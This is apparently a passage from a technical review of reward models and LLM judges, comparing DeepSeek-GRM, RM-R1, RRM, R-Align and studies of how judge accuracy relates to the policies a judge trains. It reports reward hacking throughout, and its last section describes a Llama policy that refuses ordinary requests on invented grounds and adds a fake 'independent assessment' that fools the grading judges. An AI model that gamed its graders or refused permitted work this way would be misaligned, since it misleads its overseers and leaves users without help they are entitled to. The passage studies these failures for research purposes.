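Part of the argument for principles is that varying them makes extra samples more valuable, because the judge evaluates the answers by different criteria each time. The ablations support this only weakly, because voting helped about as much without principles. Eight votes raised DeepSeek-GRM from 69.9 to 70.6, a gain of 0.7, and raised the version without principles from 67.5 to 68.0, a gain of 0.5.

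Another ablation varied how many of the 32 judgements to keep. Using only the one that the meta reward model ranked highest gave 71.5, while voting among the best 16 gave 72.8. The meta reward model is good at removing bad judgements but can't reliably pick the single best one, so the vote is still needed.

### A small judge with many votes against a large judge

Liu and colleagues also compared using computing power to sample more judgements from the 27-billion-parameter judge with using it to train a larger judge. On RewardBench, voting over 32 judgements from the smaller judge scored 88.5, while a single judgement from a version built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.4.

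This comparison covers only one of the four benchmarks, and the larger judge was less fully trained because no model above 27 billion parameters went through online reinforcement learning. It shows that a fully trained small judge can match a partly trained large one with enough votes. How a fully trained large judge would perform is unknown.

The small judge doesn't necessarily use less compute, either. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Sampling 32 judgements from a 27-billion-parameter model therefore takes more than 20 times as much compute as one DeepSeek-V3 judgement of about the same length (roughly 32 × 27 billion = 864 billion, compared with 37 billion). But the small judge needs far less memory and can generate its 32 judgements in parallel.

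### The weakness on verifiable questions

On PPE Correctness, where guessing would score 50%, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% with one judgement, while the scalar model scored 66.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a scalar model may pick up hidden features of correct answers, whereas a generative judge has to reason well enough to check the answer. For example, a judge can apply the principle "the calculation must be correct" and still miss a dropped minus sign. They found that a reference answer or longer reasoning could reduce the problem.

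The weakness also matters for general queries, because many of them involve details that can be checked. A letter to a landlord may depend on a date or an amount of interest, and a judge that can't check the amount may reward the more polished letter even if its figure is wrong.

Scalar models aren't reliably better here. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares reward models on three of the subjects in PPE Correctness. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public scalar model, averaged 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-GRM with 32 filtered votes averaged 65.0%, and the paper's own judge, RRM-32B, averaged 80.7% with a single judgement. Whether a judge produces a number or a critique therefore seems to matter less than what it learned before and during training.

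### RM-R1 and reasoning borrowed from stronger models

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to first classify each query as chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes weighted criteria, justifies them, and uses them to compare the two answers. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and then checks the answers against its own solution. It can then catch an error like the dropped minus sign, provided that it can solve the problem.

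Its first training stage also differs from DeepSeek's. Chen and colleagues asked stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write reasoning that justified the preferred answer, and fine-tuned their judge on about 8,700 examples. As in hinted sampling, the model is given the verdict before it writes the explanation, so similar shortcuts might appear. They then trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for naming the preferred answer and −1 otherwise. They also tried rewarding the correct format, but this made no significant difference.

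They added the parts of the recipe one at a time to a model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Recipe | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Prompting only | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, with written criteria | 90.1 |
| The same, with queries sorted into chat and reasoning | 90.8 |
| The same, after learning from stronger models | 91.4 |

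Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. Each addition did help, but reinforcement learning supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Telling the judge to write criteria added 0.6 points, much less than the 2.4 that Liu and colleagues attribute to principles, though the models, tests and training data all differ.

Learning from stronger models also made the training more stable. When Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a 14-billion-parameter model, its judgements grew longer as it learned to reason, but its reward fell sharply near the end. When they applied it after the fine-tuning stage, the reward rose smoothly throughout.

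RewardBench may understate the value of reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained another judge on the same full dataset to name the winner without writing any reasoning. It scored 90.9 on RewardBench, compared with 91.4 for the full recipe, but the gap was much larger on RMB, where it scored 65.9 compared with 73.0.

One example from the RM-R1 paper, a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, shows both the appeal and the limits of written criteria. The judge trained only with reinforcement learning preferred a clear, well-organised list. The full RM-R1 judge gave accuracy a weight of 40%, objected that the list contained symptoms untypical of the disease, and chose the other answer, which matched the label. But one of those symptoms, vision loss, is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease. Although the principle was sensible, the reward of +1 for a correct verdict reinforces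 the whole critique, including this error.

### Reward Reasoning Model and learning without examples

RRM's training included no examples of how to reason about a judgement. It started from versions of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1, and went straight to GRPO, with the same rewards of +1 and −1. The training data contained about 420,000 pairs. About 180,000 of them paired a right answer with a wrong answer to a verifiable question, so a program could label them without an opinion from a human or GPT-4o.

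According to Chen and colleagues, the R1-distilled models were trained on 800,000 examples, so they could already reason at length before they judged anything. A judge that starts from an ordinary chatbot may still need a first stage of such training.

RRM doesn't write principles as DeepSeek-GRM does. Its prompt contains a fixed list of criteria (such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail) and a warning not to favour an answer for its length or position. What varies from query to query is the reasoning. The developers also trained a version called DirectJudge on the same data and base model, but without reasoning, so the comparison isolates what reasoning adds:

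| RewardBench category | DirectJudge-32B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Reasoning helped a great deal on mathematics and code but made the judge worse at both kinds of chat. In the 7-billion-parameter versions, reasoning instead slightly helped on chat and hurt on safety. Still, the benefit was large only where an answer can be shown to be right or wrong. This somewhat weakens the case for the method, since its main attraction is that it can judge answers that can't be checked this way.

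RRM always compares exactly two answers and may not declare a tie. To rate a larger group, the developers run a tournament. A knockout among 16 answers needs only 15 comparisons, but it doesn't properly rank the answers below the winner. To score every answer, they compare many pairs and convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On a mathematics test with eight candidate answers per question, choosing by Elo rating gave 90.3% correct and the knockout gave 90.0%. The knockout therefore loses little accuracy with fewer comparisons when the aim is to find one good answer, but GRPO needs the Elo ratings.

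The three recipes share a final stage and differ in most other respects:

| | DeepSeek-GRM | RM-R1 | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen-2.5-Instruct, or R1-distilled Qwen | R1-distilled Qwen |
| Preparation for judging | Sampled judgements with correct verdicts, some of them hinted | About 8,700 judgements from stronger models; none for the R1-distilled versions | None |
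| Criteria | Written for each query | Written for chat; the judge solves reasoning questions first | A fixed list |
| Answers in one prompt | One or more | Two | Two |
| Output | A score for each answer | The better answer | The better answer |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | +1 or −1 for the verdict | +1 or −1 for the verdict | +1 or −1 for the verdict |

DeepSeek-GRM uses extra computing power to sample more judgements, while RM-R1 and RRM mainly use it to reason for longer. Chen and colleagues trained separate judges with limits of 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgement, and accuracy rose with the limit. A developer can also combine the two approaches. Voting across five judgements raised RRM-32B's accuracy from 80.7% to 81.7% on the verifiable questions on which DeepSeek-GRM had reached 65.0%.

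### The cost of scoring a policy

A training step on the scale of *DeepSeek-R1* needs 512 scores. With 32 votes, DeepSeek-GRM would write 1,024 judgements for that step if all 16 answers to a question fitted into one prompt, or 16,384 if it judged each answer separately. The meta reward model would also have to process every judgement.

Liu and colleagues point out that a judge can generate its samples in parallel, so a moderate number, such as eight, needn't add much delay, although each sample still adds computation. They also propose writing the principles in advance and storing them, so that the judge would write only the critiques during training. The judge could then no longer tailor its principles to the policy's latest outputs.

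The April 2025 version of their paper lists using such judges in online reinforcement learning as future work. Its experiments test DeepSeek-GRM on fixed answers from other models, so no model is being trained to raise the score. The developers of RRM did train a policy, using their judge's Elo ratings as rewards. *Think-RM*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, describes a judge with similar two-stage training and uses its pairwise verdicts to train a policy directly, without converting them into separate scores. This avoids a tournament but loses the main convenience of DeepSeek-GRM, whose scores a developer could pass to GRPO unchanged.

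## Test accuracy, sound reasons and the policy that results

A judge that does well on fixed answers may still work poorly for training a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two judges that scored almost the same on tests of judging. One was RRM-32B, whose developers had rewarded it only for correct verdicts. The other was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model less than half its size.

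| Test of judging | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (preferences of human annotators) | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 (a harder successor to RewardBench) | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |

The researchers, from the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a broad set of tests, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Neither the judges' accuracy nor the reward curves indicated that this would happen.

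### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the judges' written reasons. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation and feels terrible. Answer A offers sympathy and some advice in bullet points. Answer B explains what the amygdala does and tells the user to practise more. A judge correctly chooses A, but only because bullet points are easy to scan.

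Judging correctly for the wrong reason, such as preferring a tactful reply because it has bullet points, has been called spurious correctness. It doesn't lower the judge's score on a test of fixed answers, but a policy trained against that judge can earn reward by adding bullet points, which is easier than learning tact.

To measure it, Gemini-3-Pro compares the judge's explanation with a reference explanation and decides whether the judge identified the facts that settled the matter. Let $v_i = 1$ if it did and 0 if it didn't, let $\hat l_i$ be the judge's verdict on item $i$, and let $l_i$ be the correct one. Over $N$ items,

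$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat l_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat l_i = l_i]}, \qquad \text{F-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat l_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 1].$$

S-Corr is the share of correct verdicts that have the wrong reason. The F-Score, or fidelity score, is the share of all items on which both verdict and reason are right, so it equals accuracy × (1 − S-Corr). On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B had the wrong reason for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, which gives a fidelity score of 0.747 × 0.410, or 30.6%. Qwen3-14B had the wrong reason for 40.0% of its correct verdicts, and its fidelity score was 44.5%. RRM-32B was 0.6 points more accurate than Qwen3-14B, but its fidelity score was about 14 points lower.

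The checker also rejects explanations that are merely vague, such as "A is more detailed than B". A low fidelity score may therefore mean that a judge identified the right reason but didn't state it.

### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

The remedy in *R-Align* changes the judge's reward to

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat l = l \text{ and } v = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

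A judge now earns no reward for reaching the right verdict by a lucky guess. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations for the training data, but calling it for every judgement during training would have cost too much, so GPT-OSS-120B checked the judgements instead. For comparison, Lai and colleagues trained other judges on the same data with a reward for the verdict alone.

Verdict-only training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training that also rewarded reasons brought accuracy to 76.3% and cut spurious correctness to 29.2%. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, verdict-only training left spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 almost unchanged (45.8% before, 44.6% after).

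These judges can only compare two answers, so Lai and colleagues had another model write one answer to each prompt in advance. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer to the prewritten one and −1 otherwise. To limit padding, an answer also got −1 if it was longer than the prewritten one by more than a set margin, between 40% and 60%.

The next table shows how the policy trained with each judge performed. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. WildBench and Arena-Hard v2 test chat, with language models as graders.

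| Judge used to train the policy | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 67.6 | 50.8 | 72.8 | 26.5 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained as a judge | 64.8 | 48.8 | 79.4 | 46.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 58.3 | 47.4 | 84.3 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 64.2 | 51.5 | 89.2 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
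| 14B, untrained as a judge | 64.1 | 50.5 | 83.7 | 51.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 64.8 | 50.1 | 88.1 | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 67.2 | 49.4 | 92.6 | 60.2 | 61.7 |

All of the improvement in the policy's average score comes from the three chat tests, where its average rose from 47.4 before training to between 59.6 and 69.5 afterwards, depending on which judge trained it. On the other five tests, which have answers that a program can check, its average fell with every judge, from 57.8 to between 53.7 and 57.2.

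Training the 8B judge only on its verdicts made this trade-off worse. The policy trained with that judge was better at chat than the one trained with the untrained judge, but it scored 6.5 points lower on AIME 2025 and had a lower average score. Rewarding the judge for its reasons as well recovered most of the loss in mathematics and improved chat further, but the policy's score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 32.0 before training to 26.9.

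### How much rests on one collapse

Lai and colleagues correlated each judge's test scores with the average score of the policy it trained. The correlations for accuracy were 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE Preference, while those for fidelity were 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96.

These figures seem to rest on only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B, the published scores give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for accuracy, and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but accuracy no longer looks nearly useless. Verdict-only training lowered the 14B judge's fidelity on all three tests, yet its policy scored 0.3 points higher than the untrained judge's. A difference that small may be noise.

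The measure also depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them. Unsurprisingly, Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model tested. For RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, it was given the correct verdict before it had to justify it, by pointing to tone or formatting if it found nothing more important. This encourages the same shortcuts as hinted sampling. The references for HelpSteer3 are better supported because Gemini-3-Pro compiled them from human annotators' comments.

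People reviewed 53 of the HelpSteer3 comparisons and mostly agreed with Gemini-3-Pro about whether the explanations matched (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports Gemini-3-Pro's judgments about matching, but it doesn't test whether the reference explanations were sound.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that one verdict can have several valid reasons, but argue that the reasons must be fairly objective because strong models such as GPT-5 rarely miss the reference reason. This argument is convincing when the reason is a wrong date in a letter to a landlord, but less so for a condolence letter, where two careful readers may prefer the same version for different reasons.

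### Using human reasons

Also in February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, reported a similar result in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using reasons given by people. They had GPT-5 split annotators' comments into separate, concrete points. A judge lists its own reasons, and another model matches them one to one with the human points, so that a single broad remark can't count several times. The resulting measure, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge recovers.

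In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that people preferred. The larger model, o3, checked the length and found that the other answer never named the product. It gave three of the four reasons that people had given for their preference. The smaller o3-mini cited the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters", and gave none of the four.

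Their judges receive the product of two rewards, $R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}$. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong verdict reduces the whole reward to zero. The second is average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match people's come early in the judge's list. Suppose people gave two reasons and the judge gives three. If the judge's first and third reasons match, the second reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If its second and third match, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58. The researchers also tried rewarding reasons alone, but the judge's verdicts then stopped agreeing with its reasons.

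Verdict-only training lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1% on a test built from HelpSteer3, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. One would expect this if careful checking is difficult and an easier cue earns the same reward. With the combined reward, consistency rose to 37.2% on the HelpSteer3 test but only to 25.3% on creative writing, where the annotators were different and the judge had little relevant training data.

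Wang and colleagues then trained policies with both kinds of judge and tested them on Arena-Hard v2:

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Judge trained on verdicts | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The confidence intervals of the two trained policies overlap on hard prompts but not on creative writing. Reasons helped most on the more subjective task, which is a little surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain constraints, such as a word limit or a required element, that a careless judge ignores. Arena-Hard v2 might not detect a loss in competition mathematics like the one in the *R-Align* experiments, so the result doesn't show whether the gain came with a similar loss.

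Both methods need reference reasons. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method that works without them. The method assesses how well each judgement supports its verdict, then trains the judge to prefer the better-supported of two judgements that reach the same correct verdict. The reported gains are in judging, including accuracy on unfamiliar tests and robustness to the order of the answers. They don't show whether policies benefit too.

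### Larger reward models and longer answers

A scalar reward model gives no reasons for its scores, but a policy trained with it can still reveal which cues the reward model relies on. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained scalar reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same kind of preference data. Their RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 95.2. The researchers then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe.

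The 72B reward model produced the best policy on Arena-Hard with style control, which corrects for features such as length and formatting. The 7B model's policy scored much higher without this correction than with it. Its answers had grown longer as the reward rose, while the 72B model's policy kept its answers at a much steadier length. The 72B model's policy also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025. On code, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than a point.

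Techniques that stabilise training don't fix this weakness. With the 7B reward model, squashing extreme rewards into the range from −1 to 1 moved the best checkpoint from step 550 to step 950. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but its style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8, so the extra training seems to have improved style more than substance.

In this team's experience, a reward model with a low RewardBench score usually trains a poor policy, but the reward model with the highest score doesn't always train the best one. They suspect that differences between scores above 90 mean little, and that how easily a reward model can be exploited matters more.

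The *Nemotron-Cascade* results also suggest that chat can improve without hurting mathematics. The team left mathematics prompts out of this stage of training after finding that including them lowered AIME 2025 scores by about 2 points. With the 72B reward model, an 8B policy gained 18 points on Arena-Hard and 3.5 on AIME 2025. But it lost 20.8 points on IFEval's program-checked instructions, partly because the reward model rewarded qualities that conflicted with strict constraints. A later stage with rule-based rewards more than reversed that loss.

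### Choosing an answer and training a policy

A reward model can improve answers without any training of the policy. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared this use with reinforcement learning. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts. Most have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on them instead of the usual 50%.

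In a test of RewardBench 2, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to best-of-n selection.

They then trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores generally produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies of similar quality. These policies scored close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preference pairs without a reward model.

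That held only when the reward model suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts. Some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same contrast between selection and training on other benchmarks. They advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model.

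This may also partly explain the collapse in *R-Align* when RRM-32B was the judge. RRM-32B came from an older Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, while the six other judges came from the same Qwen3 family as the policy. However, Malik and colleagues tested scalar reward models, and the effect may be weaker for judges that write out their reasoning.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, had already found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reported that a test built around individual users' preferences tracked performance in both selection and training better than other benchmarks did.

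### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is ideal for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study these distances through the reward variance,

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

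where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers to query $x$. The variance is small when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the policy is likely to write, however well it separates others.

Suppose there are four possible answers to a query, from A, the best, to D, the worst, and the policy nearly always writes A or B:

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
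|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 50% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| B | About 50% | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| C | Almost never | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| D | Almost never | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Judge 1 ranks all six pairs correctly. Judge 2 reverses C and D, so it scores 83% on a test that includes every pair. But Judge 1's reward variance is 0.0001, compared with 0.16 for Judge 2. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, a single step of plain policy-gradient training with a step size of 1 raises the chance of A from 50% to about 50.2% with Judge 1 and to about 60% with Judge 2.

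Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward but fast with a very inaccurate one that scores one good answer far above the rest. This second proof covers only the simple kind of policy in the example, and all of the theory assumes exact gradients, which real training can only estimate.

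Their experiments used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, and a strong reward model took the place of human opinion. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy outputs and answers from an existing dataset:

| Reward model's training answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
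| Half from each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the last one were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, although an ordinary test on fixed answers would have ranked it highest.

The researchers also compressed the scores from the stand-in for human opinion without changing their order. The resulting reward was perfectly accurate and had a variance of 0.111, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Early in training, an imperfect reward model worked better than the original stand-in. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

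After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated with the true improvement at 0.83, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but this partly reflects the squeezed reward the researchers deliberately built, and it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In a separate experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest increase in that model's own reward, but not the best policy, because the model was too inaccurate.

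The variance depends on the policy's answers, so it isn't a fixed property of a reward model. The best of the four public models differed from one policy to another. A judge's usefulness can also change during a single run. With rewards of +1 for beating a fixed opponent and −1 for losing, the variance is 1 when the policy wins half the time but only 0.19 when it wins 95% of the time.

GRPO rescales low-variance rewards, so A and B in the example get the same advantages from both judges, but it also rescales the noise. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, Judge 1 will put B above A about 39% of the time, while Judge 2 almost never will. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal. In experiments with a Bradley-Terry reward model, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and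 Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved the quality and variety of the policy's answers. The change made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

Accuracy tests could account for some of this. Judge 2's error about C and D does almost no harm because the policy hardly ever writes either answer, yet ordinary accuracy penalises it as much as confusing A with B. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that weight each mistake by the harm it would do in training. Across several model families, these measures usually correlated better with the quality of the resulting policy than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

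## Training policies against judges that reason

Judges that write out their reasoning usually do better on tests of judging than judges that only output a score. It is harder to establish whether they also train better policies. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study by Meta Superintelligence Labs and Yale University, provides the most direct evidence. The researchers trained policies against both kinds of judge and had a stronger model grade the results. Only policies trained against reasoning judges scored highly, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that these policies had learned to mislead the stronger model.

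### The design

As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a stronger model in place of human opinion. This reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores. They later graded the policies with the same model, so the small judges were trained to match the judge used in the final evaluation. They chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because its reasoning is open to inspection, so the small judges could learn from that reasoning.

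The small judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which can respond with or without reasoning first. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the reference score directly. The reasoning judges, which went up to only 8 billion parameters because of their cost, first learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as well as its score, a step called distillation. They then went through GRPO with the reward

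$$R(s,\hat s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } \hat s \text{ is not a whole number from 0 to 9,} \\[4pt] 1 - \dfrac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the reference score, $\hat s$ is the small judge's score and 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the reference score is 8, a judge that gives 7 earns 0.99 and a judge that gives 2 earns 0.56. DeepSeek-GRM's rule for a single answer, by contrast, treats 7 and 2 as equally wrong. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to format their output properly. It cut malformed judgements from between 5% and 10% to under 1%.

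The researchers measured agreement with the reference judge by Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Tuning raised the non-reasoning 14B judge's score from 41.7 to 87.8. Before tuning, every model except the smallest agreed with the reference judge more when it reasoned first. After tuning, reasoning made much less difference, and the non-reasoning 14B judge scored slightly higher than the 4B reasoning judge (85.9).

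Each judge then provided the rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps with eight answers per prompt. The reward was the judge's expected score, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the judge assigns to score $x$. For example, a judge that puts 70% on 8 and 30% on 7 gives a reward of 7.7. These fractional rewards produce fewer ties than whole-number scores would.

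### The reference judge's verdict on the policies

Policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking, whatever the judge's size. Most of them eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from the reference judge rose for a while and then fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. Adding a KL penalty with that judge did not help at any of the four strengths tested.

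Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges again reached almost the maximum score from their own judge, but this time the reference judge's scores kept rising too. The reference scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then quickly. A 1.7B reasoning judge did better than its non-reasoning counterpart, but its policies still got worse late in training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues then varied the judges to find out what made the difference:

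| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, short distilled reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
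| 8B, medium distilled reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but well short of the best |
| 4B, long distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, long distilled reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement explains very little of this. The two 4B judges differ in agreement by less than a point, yet one led to reward hacking and the other to high scores. The non-reasoning judge that received rubrics had the highest agreement of all, but policies trained against it still exploited it. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rubrics for each prompt, and they had raised that judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before tuning.

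Distillation clearly mattered, because a judge that learned to reason from its reward alone was about as easy to exploit as one that didn't reason. The length of the reasoning mattered too. To vary it, the researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B at lower effort and trained 8B judges on its shorter reasoning. They kept only examples whose score matched the one it gave at high effort, which makes the comparison fairer, though the short-reasoning judge also had less training data (about 125,000 examples instead of about 164,000).

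### Whether more reasoning is worth paying for

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained each policy on 32 Nvidia A100 processors and ran the reasoning judge on another 32, for about 120 hours. Each run therefore took about 7,700 processor-hours, half of them for the judge. Based on the times they report, training the judge itself probably took between 800 and 1,500 processor-hours, considerably less than running it during policy training.

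Pairwise judging was even slower, with a run taking about six times as long as with pointwise scores on the same hardware. The researchers therefore tried it only on a small scale, with one policy.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve judging, either. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning on three tests of judging. As with RRM, reasoning helped most on mathematics and code. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little, and sometimes made verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased agreement on which proofs should pass from 72% to 84%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, about four times as much reasoning left agreement at 84% and raised the cost of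 200 gradings from $7.07 to $28.61.

Those two studies trained no policies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies using judges that check medical and scientific answers against rubrics. It compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing the critique first gave the best policy in only 3 of 16 comparisons, while writing it afterwards did so in 12. This is odd if critiques help by letting the judge think, because a critique written after the verdict can't inform it. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. The pattern was strongest with their weaker judge, a 3-billion-parameter model, and many of the differences with the stronger one were tiny. The critiques were also brief, so the result is limited evidence about judges that have learned to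 reason for a thousand tokens.

### What the high-scoring answers contained

Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising scores and found that the Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text, presented as an independent assessment, that approved of the refusal. In one case, it declined to write a 350-word essay about personal habits, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the refusal 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected 100 answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

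The researchers had already instructed the judges to give a very low score to any answer that seemed designed to manipulate them, because policies in preliminary runs had produced such answers. They then rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times with this particular strategy in mind, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. Arena-Hard v2 uses different prompts and compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and in this case GPT-4.1 was the judge. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for style:

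| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
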